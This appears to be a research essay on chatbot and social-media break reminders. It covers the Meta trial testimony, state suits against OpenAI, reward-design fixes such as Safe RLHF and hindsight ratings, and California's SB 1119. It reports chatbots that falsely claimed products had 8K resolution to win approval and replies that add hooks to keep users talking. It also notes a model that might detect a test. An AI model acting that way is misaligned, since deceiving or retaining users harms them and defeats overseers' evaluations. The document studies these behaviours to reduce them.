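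Testimony in a federal trial in Oakland revealed in August 2026 how few teenagers had set them. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Instagram's owner, Meta, of designing its apps to hook children and misleading the public about the dangers. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's mental wellbeing team in 2022 and 2023, testified that two or three of every 1,000 regular teenage users used the feature, and gave rates as low as 0.165%, MLex (2026) reported from the courtroom. The next day, the states' lawyers questioned Mosseri about an internal document that put the figure at 1.8%, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026).

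The two figures probably measure different things. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* describes the 0.165% as teenagers who switched the tool on and then took the break. The 1.8% seems to include everyone who adopted it. If both figures cover the same period, about one in eleven teenagers who adopted the tool took a break. But the figures may come from different dates. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* also describes the 0.165% differently, as the share who enabled the feature at all. By either figure, at least 98% of teenagers did not use it.

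Volichenko's team wanted to turn the feature on by default. They thought leadership was unlikely to approve this for all teenagers, so they asked to do it only for 13-year-olds joining Instagram, and leadership refused even that. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he testified, according to *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026). Core metrics here are how long and how often people use Meta's products. Volichenko said managers feared having to explain a large decline to their superiors. He also testified that when he raised the feature's low uptake, his manager told him not to worry because the team existed partly to protect Meta against coming lawsuits.

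Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, had told the jury a week earlier that such features were "designed to fail". In Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), he compares an optional safety setting to an air bag the driver has to turn on before every trip.

On cross-examination by Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, Volichenko conceded that even this small share came to hundreds of thousands of teenagers. He also agreed that the reminder would never appear for some heavy users, who open the app many times a day but never for long. When Stekloff asked whether the company's communication had been a sham, Volichenko replied, "No, it was accurate." He added that the team had reached its goal, with uptake he called almost negligible, but that the goal wasn't ambitious enough.

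### What Mosseri said

Mosseri told the court that the pop-ups "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that he wished Instagram had fixed the feature sooner. He confirmed that Meta had never disclosed that only 1–2% of teenagers would use it, and that parents had no way of knowing this. He objected to the focus on one feature among many, saying there were "no silver bullets".

He also offered a different explanation for the low uptake. "Most teens didn't want it," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), and Instagram went ahead anyway. If that is right, the 1.8% reflects low demand and is weak evidence of Meta's intentions. The explanation is reasonable for an opt-in feature, but it doesn't account for the refusal to turn the feature on for new 13-year-olds, who could have turned it off if they disliked it. People who have trouble stopping may also be the least likely to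 look for a setting that interrupts them.

Mosseri and Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, confirmed parts of Volichenko's account. Mosseri acknowledged the low uptake, and Fogu said the company knew fewer people would use the feature if it wasn't the default. The claim that leadership refused because of core metrics rests mainly on Volichenko, one former employee who had left unhappy. He testified under subpoena, and the states did not pay him.

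Instagram made Take a Break the default for teenagers in September 2024, when it launched separate teen accounts. Mosseri said this made the early figures "entirely moot". Jason Slothouber, the lawyer questioning him for Colorado, replied that Meta had made the change only after the states sued in 2023.

Meta said in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions on. This is much better evidence of reach than the 90% in the blog post, because it covers everyone in the age group with a teen account. But the figure doesn't show that these teenagers want the restrictions, because those under 16 need a parent's consent to turn them off. It also doesn't show how many close Instagram when the pop-up appears.

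### How 90% and 0.2% can both be true

Imagine 100,000 teenagers, of whom 220 turn the reminder on and 200 keep it on. Retention, the share of adopters who keep the feature, is 200/220, or 91%. Uptake, the share of all teenagers who have it on, is 200/100,000, or 0.2%. The two are related by

uptake = share who turn it on × share of those who keep it on

The trial's higher figure fits just as well, since 2% × 90% = 1.8%. A 90% retention rate is compatible with any uptake from almost zero to 90%. Stekloff's point also holds, because 0.2% of 100 million teenagers would be 200,000.

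If each of those 200 teenagers used Instagram for 20 minutes less per day, a generous assumption, average use across all 100,000 would fall by 0.04 minutes, or 2.4 seconds. If the reminder were on by default, 90% kept it and each of them used Instagram for only 2 minutes less per day, the average would fall by 1.8 minutes, 45 times as much. An operator that tracks average use would therefore barely notice a very effective opt-in reminder, but could notice a weak one that is on by default. That makes the resistance Volichenko described easier to understand.

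TikTok's prompt was on by default for minors but, if the complaint is accurate, hardly changed what they did. Almost no teenagers used Instagram's reminder, though it may have worked for those who did. An evaluator who checked only uptake would have approved of TikTok's prompt, and one who checked only how the feature affected the people who used it might have approved of Instagram's.

### How the Oakland case ended

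The trial stopped in its second week. Meta signed a settlement on 25 August, the day Mosseri took the stand, and the states announced it the next day. The court has since entered the consent judgment that makes the terms binding, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. So the jury never gave a verdict, and the judge never ruled on whether Meta had misled anyone. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and US territories, without admitting wrongdoing. It will pay the full amount only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap also settle and change their products.

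The states' settlement with Meta supplements break reminders with limits that stop teenagers even if they want to continue. Take a Break stays on by default and now appears after every 15 minutes of use, Platformer reports, but teenagers also face a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a block on most features from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

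The settlement also prohibits Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features and gives an independent auditor broad access to company information. The auditor must report regularly and can take concerns to the attorneys general. With this access, an auditor could compare teenagers' use before and after a change, and could discover an uptake of 1.8% without a lawsuit.

### What chatbot companies have published

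ChatGPT's break reminder does better than the original Take a Break on one of the four questions, because OpenAI introduced it for all users instead of leaving them to find it. Little is public on the other three. OpenAI has said how it measures the success of the whole product, but not what would make the reminder a success, how much lost use it would accept, or how many users stop when the reminder appears.

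OpenAI publishes figures on what ChatGPT writes, such as the 97% of responses that met its standards on emotional dependence. Those figures measure the model's replies, not what users did afterwards. Character.AI doesn't appear to have published any data on how its reminders affect users. Anthropic's break nudges for Claude are opt-in, so the first figure to ask for is the share of users who turn them on. If that share is as low as Instagram's, the nudges can't have much effect on the average user, however good they are.

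A company's silence about its tests is weak evidence on its own, because companies keep most product tests private, including favourable ones. Still, there is reason not to assume that a chatbot company would judge a reminder by what it does for users. OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update because users in the A/B test liked it, even though the company's own testers had doubts.

An evaluator can ask for specific numbers:

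- how many users saw the reminder, as a share of all users and of those who chatted past the threshold
- how much the reminder changed total use in a randomized trial, if the company ran one
- what fall in use would have stopped the launch

If the company offers a percentage instead, the evaluator should ask what it is a percentage of. ChatGPT's break reminder has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". If OpenAI left out the people who pressed "Keep chatting", it could truthfully report that everyone else who pressed a button called the reminder helpful.

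Who makes the decision also matters. In December 2025, a group of state attorneys general sent AI companies a letter asking them, among other things, to separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the concerns. Such a separation would prevent conditions like the one Kentucky attributes to Zhu.

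### The eight-state suit against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over how it had presented ChatGPT's safety. Each filed a separate suit in their own state's courts, but they coordinated the suits and used the same outside counsel, so the complaints share long identical passages. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

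The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, while ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states accuse the company of a "façade of safety" that includes an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research and the age rating OpenAI claimed for its app. The states also say that some guardrails are easy to get around, and that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of emotion to increase engagement. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

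OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes it as saying that no system can be perfect and that it would add to existing safeguards "such as the parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections". In earlier trials, Meta had made a similar argument, citing Take a Break as a concrete step it had taken against excessive use. Like TikTok, OpenAI mentioned the reminder in its reply but gave no figure for its effect.

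The company did give a figure for use. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, it said, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, and nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. If so, excessive use is much less common on ChatGPT than on TikTok, where the average in Kentucky's complaint was seven times as high. But an average can't show how many teenagers use it heavily. If 5% of them chatted for three hours a day and the rest for six minutes, the average would be

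0.05 × 180 + 0.95 × 6 = 14.7 minutes

ChatGPT for Teens shows its reminder only after 90 minutes of activity, so a typical teenager would never see it. Judging the reminder requires knowing how many teenagers reach that threshold and what they do after seeing it.

These allegations are at an early stage, and the states still have to prove them. In November 2026 California's attorney general also sued OpenAI, alleging deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. If any of the cases reaches discovery, when each side has to hand over documents, the states could request the break reminder's test results and OpenAI's launch criteria for it. Instagram's uptake figure took almost five years and a trial to reach the parents for whom Mosseri had written his blog post.

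## Change the reward or the product so that the behaviour holds

In the 3 a.m. example, a bonus of 0.3 for every reply that suggested rest preserved the suggestion, but only 4.5% of replies let the user go. A simple repair is to pay the bonus only to reply A, which suggests sleep and says goodnight. With β still at 0.1, the formula gives these shares after training:

| Bonus for reply A | A: suggests rest, lets the user go | B: suggests rest, adds a hook | C: continues |
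|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 26.5% | 72.1% |
| 0.3 | 22.6% | 20.8% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 68.3% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 1.6% | 4.3% |

Moving the same 0.3 to the right reply makes that reply five times as common, but its share is still far below the 80% it had before training. Keeping it at 80% requires a bonus of about 0.56.

The developer also has to make the bonus large enough to hold up under stronger training. Users' approval of reply C is 0.6 higher than of reply A, so with a bonus below 0.6, reply C still scores highest and stronger training moves the model towards it. At a β of 0.05, the model gives reply A 1.7% of the time with a bonus of 0.3 and 98.1% of the time with a bonus of 0.7. A developer can estimate the approval gap beforehand by scoring pairs of replies with its reward model.

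A bonus that large can do harm, because the model would also learn to send away a nurse on a night shift or someone who has just said he is afraid to be alone. A grader therefore has to judge whether leaving would help this user, as well as whether the reply lets the user leave. Graders also miss some harmful behaviour. When Williams and colleagues filtered out one harmful behaviour, the model learned a subtler one. Here, the model might drop the question from reply B and say instead that it will be waiting.

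Rewarding reply A for letting the user go still rewards a property of the text, but it gets closer to the outcome without rewarding the model for driving people away. Rewarding the log-off itself would also reward frightening lies and replies so unhelpful that people leave.

### Safety as a constraint

A bonus for the desired behaviour is only one part of the total reward, so enough approval for something else can outweigh it. Meta's chatbot was trained with fixed weights for safety and helpfulness, and its scores on both fell when researchers added a reward for Love reactions. Developers can instead set a limit on harm and have training adjust the weight on safety to keep the model within that limit.

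Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this with two scoring models. Paid workers compared responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful responses a positive number and harmless ones a negative number. Training then seeks the highest average reward for which the average cost stays within a limit. It gives each response a combined score of

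reward − λ × cost

λ (lambda), called the Lagrange multiplier, works like a price on harm. With fixed weights, a developer chooses that price once. Safe RLHF keeps adjusting it during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, writes the adjustment as

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × excess

The excess is how far the average cost is above the limit, and α sets how fast λ changes. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and the excess is 0.5, λ rises to 1.05. If the average cost is instead 0.5 below the limit, λ falls to 0.95, and helpfulness counts for relatively more.

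In the 3 a.m. example, the developer could give replies B and C a cost of 1 and reply A a cost of 0, then require an average cost of at most 0.2. Training would bring λ to about 0.56, the same as the bonus that keeps reply A at 80%, without anyone having to calculate it. If users' approval of reply C then rose from 0.8 to 0.9, a fixed bonus would let reply A fall to about 64% of replies, whereas a new round of training with the constraint would raise λ to about 0.64 and keep reply A at 80%.

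Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of the method to Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their test prompts. After the third round, the figure was 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. The improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because from the second round the researchers added new prompts that had provoked harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the multiplier's effect. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than the adjustable multiplier when GPT-4 judged the responses.

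The workers also agreed with one another more often when asked about helpfulness and harm separately, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. A developer could easily copy this part, for example by asking raters whether a warning was useful and, separately, whether they enjoyed reading it.

The constraint applies to an average, which is a serious weakness when vulnerable users are rare. A chatbot that failed 2% of users every time would still meet a limit of 5%. The general theory behind Safe RLHF allows several limits at once, so a developer could set a separate one for users who show signs of risk, provided it can recognize them. In the second and third rounds, the cost models also misclassified about one test response in seven. The method covered only single exchanges, so it would not catch an attempt to keep the user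 talking that comes one reply after the goodnight.

Later researchers have changed the constraint in several ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The second is more promising for a neglected 2%, because an average can hide a few very bad cases. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes, which could spare an operator from retraining. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, so researchers don't agree that the multiplier has to change. Dai and colleagues tested requests for harmful content, so it is still a prediction that a constraint would preserve a referral or a goodnight.

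### Ask for the rating later

Even with a constraint, someone has to decide what counts as harm. For many kinds of advice, the user is the best judge, but only after seeing how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback given in hindsight trains a more honest model.

The main setting was an online shop. The chatbot could see each product's features but the customer could not, so a customer who wanted a television with 8K resolution had to rely on the chatbot. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had decided and found out whether the product met the requirement. A larger language model played the customers and simulated what happened next. The simulation did not depend on what the chatbot had claimed, so exaggerating a product's qualities could not improve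 the outcome that customers rated.

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while the value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, it falsely said that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while the version trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. They scored each person −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with the cheapest scoring 1.

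| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used the immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots almost equal, with the worse one very slightly ahead.

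Shopping is a favourable case, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. The participants also chose from a few set questions and read answers written in advance. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over a long time and in several stages, as those of most medical and emotional advice do. The effect on other behaviour was smaller. On a separate measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, the hindsight version scored 0.667, against 0.685 for the original model and 0.700 for the version trained on immediate ratings.

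The 3 a.m. chatbot could ask real users the next afternoon how they feel about the previous night's conversation, instead of simulating them. Suppose their answers give reply A a score of 0.6 and replies B and C 0.4 each. After training on those scores, the chatbot would use reply A about 97% of the time without any bonus.

Later ratings also account for an objection to all these repairs, which is that people may keep talking because the conversation is worth having. Someone recently bereaved might be glad the next day that the chatbot kept talking. If so, reply C would score highly in such conversations and training would preserve it, whereas a blanket bonus for saying goodnight would not preserve it.

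Asking users for feedback later produces less data, and produces it more slowly. Few people will answer a question about yesterday's chat, and those who have left for good may never see it. Some won't know that the advice was bad, like the Claude users who acted on false beliefs and still gave high ratings. Asking later works best where the user eventually learns the truth, so an operator still needs expert review for cases such as a missed diagnosis.

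### Let a behaviour test block a launch

Any change to the reward may fail, so the company needs a test that can stop a release. OpenAI promised such a test for sycophancy after it withdrew the GPT-4o update. It has since also classed emotional reliance on AI as a safety risk, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. Clinicians helped it define unhealthy attachment, and it trained the default GPT-5 model to discourage people from relying exclusively on ChatGPT.

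A test that can block a launch needs a threshold set in advance and enough conversations to check whether the chatbot meets it. Suppose a company requires that fewer than 1% of its chatbot's goodnight messages contain a hook to keep the user talking. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of producing no hooks in 299 test conversations (0.99²⁹⁹). So the company needs about 300 conversations without a hook to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and another 300 for each group of users it wants to check separately.

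The test becomes weaker with each new version the company tries. If it tries ten versions, each with a true rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck. The company should therefore test the passing version on new conversations before release, and repeat the count on real conversations after launch in case the model detected the test.

The company also has to decide what counts as a failure, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents that help. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should not flatter people, or foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself", when this isn't in their genuine interest. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return for the value they get and not out of compulsion. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on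 Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

The "on reflection" standard is close to a hindsight rating, so an evaluator could test it by asking people a week later whether they are comfortable with how much they relied on Claude. The constitution also describes moralizing and paternalism as disrespectful and treats excessive caution as a real drawback. A launch test that counted only missing warnings would push a model towards the preachiness Anthropic is trying to avoid, so the test should include conversations that don't need a warning and count any warning in them as a failure.

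OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy. It gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule, but a user can override a "guideline" implicitly, through the context of the conversation. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. An evaluator should therefore check the level of any protective instruction. If advice to rest were only a guideline, a user who clearly wanted to keep talking might override it. The essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, says the aim is for ChatGPT to be warm without seeking emotional bonds.

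Written policies describe intentions, and OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Its early results on how well its models follow the document showed, by the company's own account, both progress and room for improvement. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the company also released the test prompts, so anyone can run them on a newer model. But a broad test of whether a model follows its rules doesn't measure whether people who use it for months become dependent on it.

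After OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that experts think the company must first prove it can be trusted. The same doubt applies to every repair described so far. Outsiders have reason to want more than a company's word, because the company itself chooses the reward, the limit and the threshold.

### Defaults and time limits in California law

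A safeguard built into the product doesn't depend on what the model has learned to write. If the product closes a chat after an hour, the chat ends even if the model's last message encouraged the user to keep talking. California now requires some safeguards of this kind for minors who use companion chatbots, which the law defines broadly as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs.

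The state's first law on the subject, SB 243, relies on reminders. According to LegiScan's text of *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company that knows a user is a minor must by default show a clear notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. It had passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), and OpenAI supported it. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, adds time limits that apply unless a parent changes them:

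| | SB 243 (2025) | SB 1119 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders for minors | At least every three hours | Required, but the company chooses how often |
| Longest single session | No limit | One hour |
| Total time per day | No limit | Two hours |
| Push notifications | Not covered | Off by default |
| Replies that discourage breaks | Not covered | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent them |
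| Evidence that safeguards work | Not required | Audit report must document the company's tests |

SB 1119 also deletes the three-hour reminder requirement. The duties the bill creates start on 1 July 2027, but its text doesn't delay the deletion, and new California laws normally take effect in January. The legal duty to remind minors to take breaks may therefore lapse for six months.

The rule on discouraging breaks comes close to banning reply B. It also covers suggesting that a child needs to return often, and separate rules cover excessive flattery and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. An operator would plainly be in trouble if its companion said it would be hurt by the user leaving. Hinting that there is "one more thing" to say kept people longest, but this tactic is harder to classify because the chatbot never tells anyone to stay.

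The time limits have gaps too. The law doesn't define how long a child has to stop before a new session begins, so a company could start a new one after a one-minute pause. The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager who uses three companies' chatbots could spend six hours a day on them. Still, a child can't dismiss a limit the way people dismiss a reminder.

### Objections to time limits

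Three weeks before California's legislature finished with the bill, Ambrose (2026) argued against several rules of this type in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. The report advises lawmakers not to regulate time limits, rely on warning labels, ban chatbots for minors, describe chatbot use as addiction or scapegoat sycophancy. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for effective rules, and favours parental controls, more research and specific measures for conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts.

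The evidence on warnings partly supports Ambrose, since the message was the only part of the one sec pop-up that didn't reduce viewing. Ambrose wants parents to be able to set time limits, because families differ, and SB 1119 lets parents change them. The dispute over limits is only about what happens when parents do nothing. Under Ambrose's approach, a child whose parents never open the settings has no limit. Instagram's experience with Take a Break as an opt-in feature suggests that this would be most children.

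The default also harms some teenagers, though. SB 1119 allows changes to the limits only if a parent's account is linked to the child's, so a 17-year-old whose parents won't set one up can't get a third hour, even to finish schoolwork. Probably few teenagers chat for two hours a day, but those who do may include some with nobody else to talk to.

Losing access could matter most in a crisis. The section on time limits has no exception for a child in distress, though another section requires the company to refer a child at risk to a crisis service. The company could reduce the danger by keeping a helpline button on the screen after the chat closes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a broader objection to a social media law that Newsom signed on the same day, saying it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences" (Lecher, 2026, *California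 enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The chatbot law is milder, since it still allows two hours a day.

The objection that limits are paternalistic is much stronger for adults, but letting them choose their own limit largely answers it. An operator could let people decide in the afternoon when the product will close to them that night, and delay any later change until the next day. A user at 3 a.m. would then be bound by a decision they made with a clearer head. Only people who want such a limit would set one, so it can't replace a better reward for everyone else.

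### Whether the laws require evidence

From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and to describe their protocols for suicidal thoughts. They must use evidence-based methods to measure those thoughts, but the law does not require them to count how many minors took a break, so a company could comply fully even if its break reminders had no effect.

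SB 1119 goes further by requiring an independent auditor to describe the company's safeguards against harm to children and include "documentation of the testing that was performed to evaluate the efficacy" of those safeguards. Companies must also test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. This second test is useful, but it doesn't measure how the features affect children and parents.

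The audit rule sets no minimum effect and doesn't require a randomized trial, so a company might satisfy it by testing only whether the reminder appears on time. But the auditor has a right to the documents needed for the audit, so could ask for results from a group of users who saw no reminder and for the rule the company used to decide whether to keep the feature.

Parents and the rest of the public will see only a high-level summary of the audit. The full report stays with the company unless the attorney general has cause to request it, and even then it remains confidential. For chatbots already on the market, the first audit is due by 1 January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.
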